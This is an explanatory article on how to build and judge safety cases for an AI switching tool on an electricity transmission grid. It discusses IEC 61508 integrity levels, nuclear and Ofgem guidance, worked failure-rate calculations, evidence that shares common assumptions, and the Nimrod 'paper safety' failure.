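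A supplier might notice that one harmful recommendation in 10,000 demands matches SIL 3 in the first column. But the switching tool gets 20 demands a day, so the second column applies. One harmful recommendation every 500 days is one in 12,000 hours, which is about eight times too frequent even for SIL 1. The later version, with 288 demands a day, would miss SIL 1 by a factor of 120. (The comparison is harsh, because the safety claim also counts recommendations that a safeguard would block.)

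Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail at random from records of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are usually there from the start. For software, IEC 61508 therefore recommends development techniques such as structured specifications, code reviews and tests that exercise every branch of a program. The recommendations get stricter at higher levels. The link between these techniques and the failure rates in the table rests largely on expert judgement.

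Learned components fit this approach badly. Nobody can write down the correct answer for every state of the grid, and an engineer who reads a neural network's weights learns almost nothing about its behaviour. A single test can run nearly every line of the network's code, so full code coverage is little evidence that the network behaves correctly. The behaviour comes mostly from the training data, and retraining can change all of it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against using it for that purpose at SIL 2 and above.

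ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies AI in two ways to help close the gap. The first classification is by technology, since existing safety standards may be enough for some AI, other AI may need additional methods, and no sufficient set of methods is known for the rest. The second is by how the AI is used, from making decisions within a safety function to having no possible influence on one. The advisory switching tool would probably count as having an indirect influence on a safety function, while the later version might be part of one.

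The technical report contains no requirements, so a supplier can't conform to it. ISO and IEC have followed it with work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. For now, it is often easier to assign a safety level to a conventional safeguard and none to the AI. The transmission company would then have to find out whether its power-flow program was developed to such a level.

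### Nuclear regulators

British nuclear regulation already combines two kinds of evidence for software. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a company to show that the developers worked to a high standard and, separately, to build confidence through independent checks of the finished product. Neither kind of evidence can make up for the lack of the other.

In September 2024 ONR and its Canadian and US counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to start from existing nuclear safety practice and to consider how much autonomy the AI has and how bad a failure could be. They treat human factors, the design of the surrounding system and management of the AI throughout its life as parts of the same problem. The paper gives principles but sets no failure rate that an AI component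 must meet.

ONR had also tried out the questions in a regulatory sandbox it ran with the Environment Agency, in which companies and regulators examined possible uses of AI. It reported on the sandbox in 2023. Nuclear plants have begun by using AI for tasks far from reactor control. For example, Pacific Gas and Electric announced in late 2024 that it was installing generative AI at Diablo Canyon in California to search the plant's documents.

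### A case for the advisory tool

Suppose the company wants to show that a harmful action recommended by the switching tool reaches the grid on no more than one demand in 100,000, or about once in 14 years at 20 demands a day. The table sets out the case, using invented results.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What it supports | Remaining doubt | What would remove or reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
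| The tool works only within its operating conditions | Tests of the input check | The tool turns off when a listed quantity is out of range | Nobody may have listed an important quantity, such as hidden solar output | Reviews after unexpected events |
| The tool gives a harmful recommendation on at most 1 demand in 1,000 | 3,000 archived demands without one | That rate on days like those in the archive | Only about 30 demands had three lines out | Turning the tool off on such days |
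| The power-flow check misses at most 1 harmful recommendation in 1,000 | 3,000 invented harmful actions, all blocked | That rate for mistakes of the kinds invented | The tool's real mistakes may be harder to catch | Adding real mistakes from tests and earlier versions |
| The line ratings are correct | 59 randomly chosen ratings, all correct | At most 5% of ratings are wrong | Up to 25 of the 500 lines could have a wrong rating | Checking all 500 |
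| The grid responds as the power-flow program predicts | Replays of 59 past switching actions | A known error margin for line loads | The program can't show oscillations or solar farms disconnecting | Dynamic simulation of the tool's commonest actions |
| The tool never recommends operating a breaker under a work permit | Proof of the permit rule | The rule holds for every breaker | Somebody may forget to enter a permit | Physical locks and site inspections |
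| The version in use is the one tested | Comparison of the installed files | The files are identical | A model on another firm's server may change | A local copy of every model |
| Operators reject harmful advice | 30 seeded errors, all rejected | They miss at most about 10% of similar errors | They knew it was a drill | Unannounced drills over several months |

If the tool's errors and the check's errors are independent, the second and third rows give a rate of one in a million, a tenth of the claimed rate. This calculation doesn't count the operators, who provide extra protection.

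The evidence doesn't support this result for days with three lines out. The 30 archived demands from such days are too few to rule out a harmful recommendation on one demand in ten, so even with the check, the rate on those days could be one in 10,000. The company can therefore reduce the limit in the operating conditions from three lines out to two. This makes the tool less useful, but the claim no longer covers days for which there is hardly any evidence.

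Confidence in the whole case is also lower than confidence in any single row. If the company is 95% confident in each of the seven sub-claims it needs, and they are independent, it can be only about 70% confident in all of them. To be 95% confident in the whole case, it would need to be more than 99% confident in each. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon, so the company should spend its next month on the line ratings rather than on another 3,000 archived demands.

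An expert's doubt about a claimed failure probability can matter more than the probability itself. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows that if an expert has doubt x about a claim that the failure probability is at most y, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is x + y − xy. With 5% doubt, this is about one in 20, whether the claimed probability is one in 10,000 or one in a million. A short period of successful use rules out the most extreme possibilities, but claiming a lower failure probability still adds little if the doubt stays the same.

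### When two lines of evidence share an assumption

Two lines of evidence may seem much stronger than one, because if each leaves a 10% doubt and the doubts are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare combining arguments in this way to using differently designed software to reduce the effect of human error. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, analysed an idealised case with two such lines of evidence, or "legs".

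Suppose the company supports a claim with an archive test and a simulation, each of which leaves a 10% doubt. Both use the same network model, which has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. If it does, neither leg supports the claim. If the model is right, each leg still has a 5.3% chance of being wrong for reasons of its own. The chance that both are wrong is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 0.053

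or 5.3%, more than five times the 1% that independence would give. A third line of evidence from the same network model would lower the figure only to 5.0%. Checking the model until the chance of a serious error fell to 0.5% would lower it to 0.8%, without any further tests of the tool.

The safety case for the advisory tool combines the archive test, the power-flow check and the operators' screens, but all three use the same line ratings, so none would reveal a wrong rating. If one wrong rating made the tool's recommendation harmful on one demand in 20,000, that error alone would put the rate of harm at five times the claimed limit of one in 100,000. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI in robots and other machines, warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure.

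Littlewood and Wright also found that better test results can reduce confidence in a system. Rushby explains in *Hugin Intro* that an unexpectedly long run of successes raises doubts about whether the people judging the tests would notice a failure. Suppose engineers expect a tool to fail once in 10,000 demands and think there is a 5% chance that their check detects no failures. A run of 30,000 demands with no recorded failures has about a 5% chance of occurring if the check works, but is certain if the check detects nothing. After such a run, the probability that the check detects nothing rises from 5% to about 51%.

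According to Rushby, these paradoxes disappear when one of the legs resembles an ideal proof, which aims to show that the system has no faults. No such leg is available for the whole switching tool, but the company can test the check directly. If engineers mix 100 known harmful recommendations into the 30,000 demands and the check finds all of them, it can clearly detect some harmful recommendations, though it might still miss other kinds.

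### When the tool acts by itself

Most of this case doesn't apply to the later version. The operators' row no longer applies because nobody approves the actions. The rate in the claim also has to change. At 288 demands a day, one harmful action in 100,000 demands is about one a year. To keep it to one in 14 years, the company would need a rate of about one in 1.4 million. The tool and the power-flow check together reached only one in a million, even assuming their errors are independent.

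The archive test loses much of its value too, because the archived demands come from a grid that people operated. The power-flow check still works, but the backup controller must handle every overload that remains after an action is blocked. The company therefore has to add sub-claims that this controller takes over in time, that it has enough spare generation, and that a series of individually safe actions can't leave the grid in a state that operators can't recover from.

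Other parts of the case still apply when the tool becomes automatic. The line ratings are as correct as before, and the proof of the permit rule holds if engineers apply it to the tool's commands as well as its recommendations. The comparison of installed files remains valid, although a malicious update could now operate breakers directly. A supplier who presents the advisory version's good record as the main evidence for the automatic version leaves out the sub-claims that are hardest to support.

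### Paper safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's existing safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

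The people who wrote the case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The review also found that the contractor left about 40% of the hazards open when it finished. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for the case exceeded £3 million, and that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks introduced by the refuelling modification.

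Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and safety cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, called the result "paper safety". The faults he lists include excessive length, obscure language, audits that check only process and a lack of input from the people who operate the equipment. An AI supplier could easily produce a case with all four faults. Language models can now write hundreds of pages of plausible argument in an afternoon, so length is even weaker evidence of effort than it was in 2005.

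Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that safety engineers should try to show that it is unsafe. The transmission company has an obvious motive for this bias once it has paid for the switching tool and promised savings to its board.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team misused the method. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases and proposed calling them "Risk Cases". Human Factors 101 quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

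Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They note that outside reviewers usually arrive late, so they want the company to record defeaters from the start. They also suggest a separate team could write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For the switching tool, that team might enter a wrong rating in a copy of the network model and see whether anything stops the resulting recommendation.

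These remedies are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and in research projects, but were still planning to evaluate the approach in industry. A countercase can also become a formality if the people who write it report to the manager who bought the tool. One practical test of a case's usefulness is whether writing it led the company to change anything, such as turning the tool off when three lines are out and checking all 500 ratings. A case that leaves the tool, limits and staffing unchanged deserves suspicion.

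### How much evidence is enough?

British energy companies don't yet have an agreed way to combine partial evidence into a case for safety. In its June 2026 call for views on AI assurance, Ofgem asked how companies show that their AI works as intended and how rigorous the evidence should be for high-impact or safety-critical uses. It acknowledged that governance and risk frameworks may not provide enough confidence about how AI performs in practice. It also wanted assurance to cover how the whole system behaves and how it connects to operational controls.

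Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026) recommends comparing the AI with what would happen without it. A company should explain which alternatives it considered, why it chose this design, who benefits and who bears the risks. The consultancy wants stronger evidence as a tool gains authority, and it warns that having human review does not prove that the review works. But it argues that controls which remove most of a tool's benefit may be no better than weak ones.

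This comparison could change the conclusion about the switching tool. Suppose operators who work without the tool choose a harmful action on one demand in 500. A tool that gives a harmful recommendation on one demand in 1,000 would then be an improvement, even though that rate is ten times the original target of one in 10,000. Few companies are likely to know their operators' rate, but engineers could find it by recalculating past switching actions the same way they recalculate the tool's recommendations. Hawkins and colleagues also accept the performance of an existing system as one basis for deciding how much risk to tolerate. However, a company could justify a poor tool by comparing it with an existing practice that is also poor.

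Frontier Economics opposes universal error rates set by the regulator. Oxera, another economics consultancy, wants numerical limits that depend on the risk, because it considers terms such as "algorithmic fairness" too uncertain to apply. It also wants Ofgem to require continuous monitoring and tests on messy real-world data instead of static audits. The two positions are compatible if Ofgem specifies how a company should set its limit and lets the company choose the number. They conflict if Ofgem wants to compare companies, because two transmission operators with similar grids could choose limits that differ by a factor of ten.

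Internal auditors would put more weight on independent review within the company. The Chartered IIA's *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input* asks Ofgem to recognise internal audit as a key source of assurance and to give principles and practical examples instead of detailed requirements. The institute says internal auditors shouldn't duplicate technical validation of the model. An internal auditor could therefore confirm that every doubt in the case for the switching tool has an owner and a deadline, but someone else would have to judge whether 3,000 archived demands are enough. Each of these respondents recommends the kind of work that its members or consultants do, which is a reason to read the proposals together.

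techUK's paper of 30 November addresses a question that comes before the amount of evidence. Buckley reports that it wants government, regulators and industry to develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards. Without such criteria, one company might write a full assurance case for its switching tool while another treats the same tool as ordinary office software.

In November 2026 Ofgem opened a further consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, on proposed good practice guidance. In June it had said that any guidance would complement its existing rules and that it was not proposing new legal requirements. Guidance could still make safety cases easier to compare if it led companies to state their failure-rate target, the number and type of demands they tested, the assumptions their pieces of evidence have in common, and the doubts they have accepted.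 Ofgem could then see, for example, that one company had accepted a 5% doubt about its line ratings while its neighbour had checked every line.
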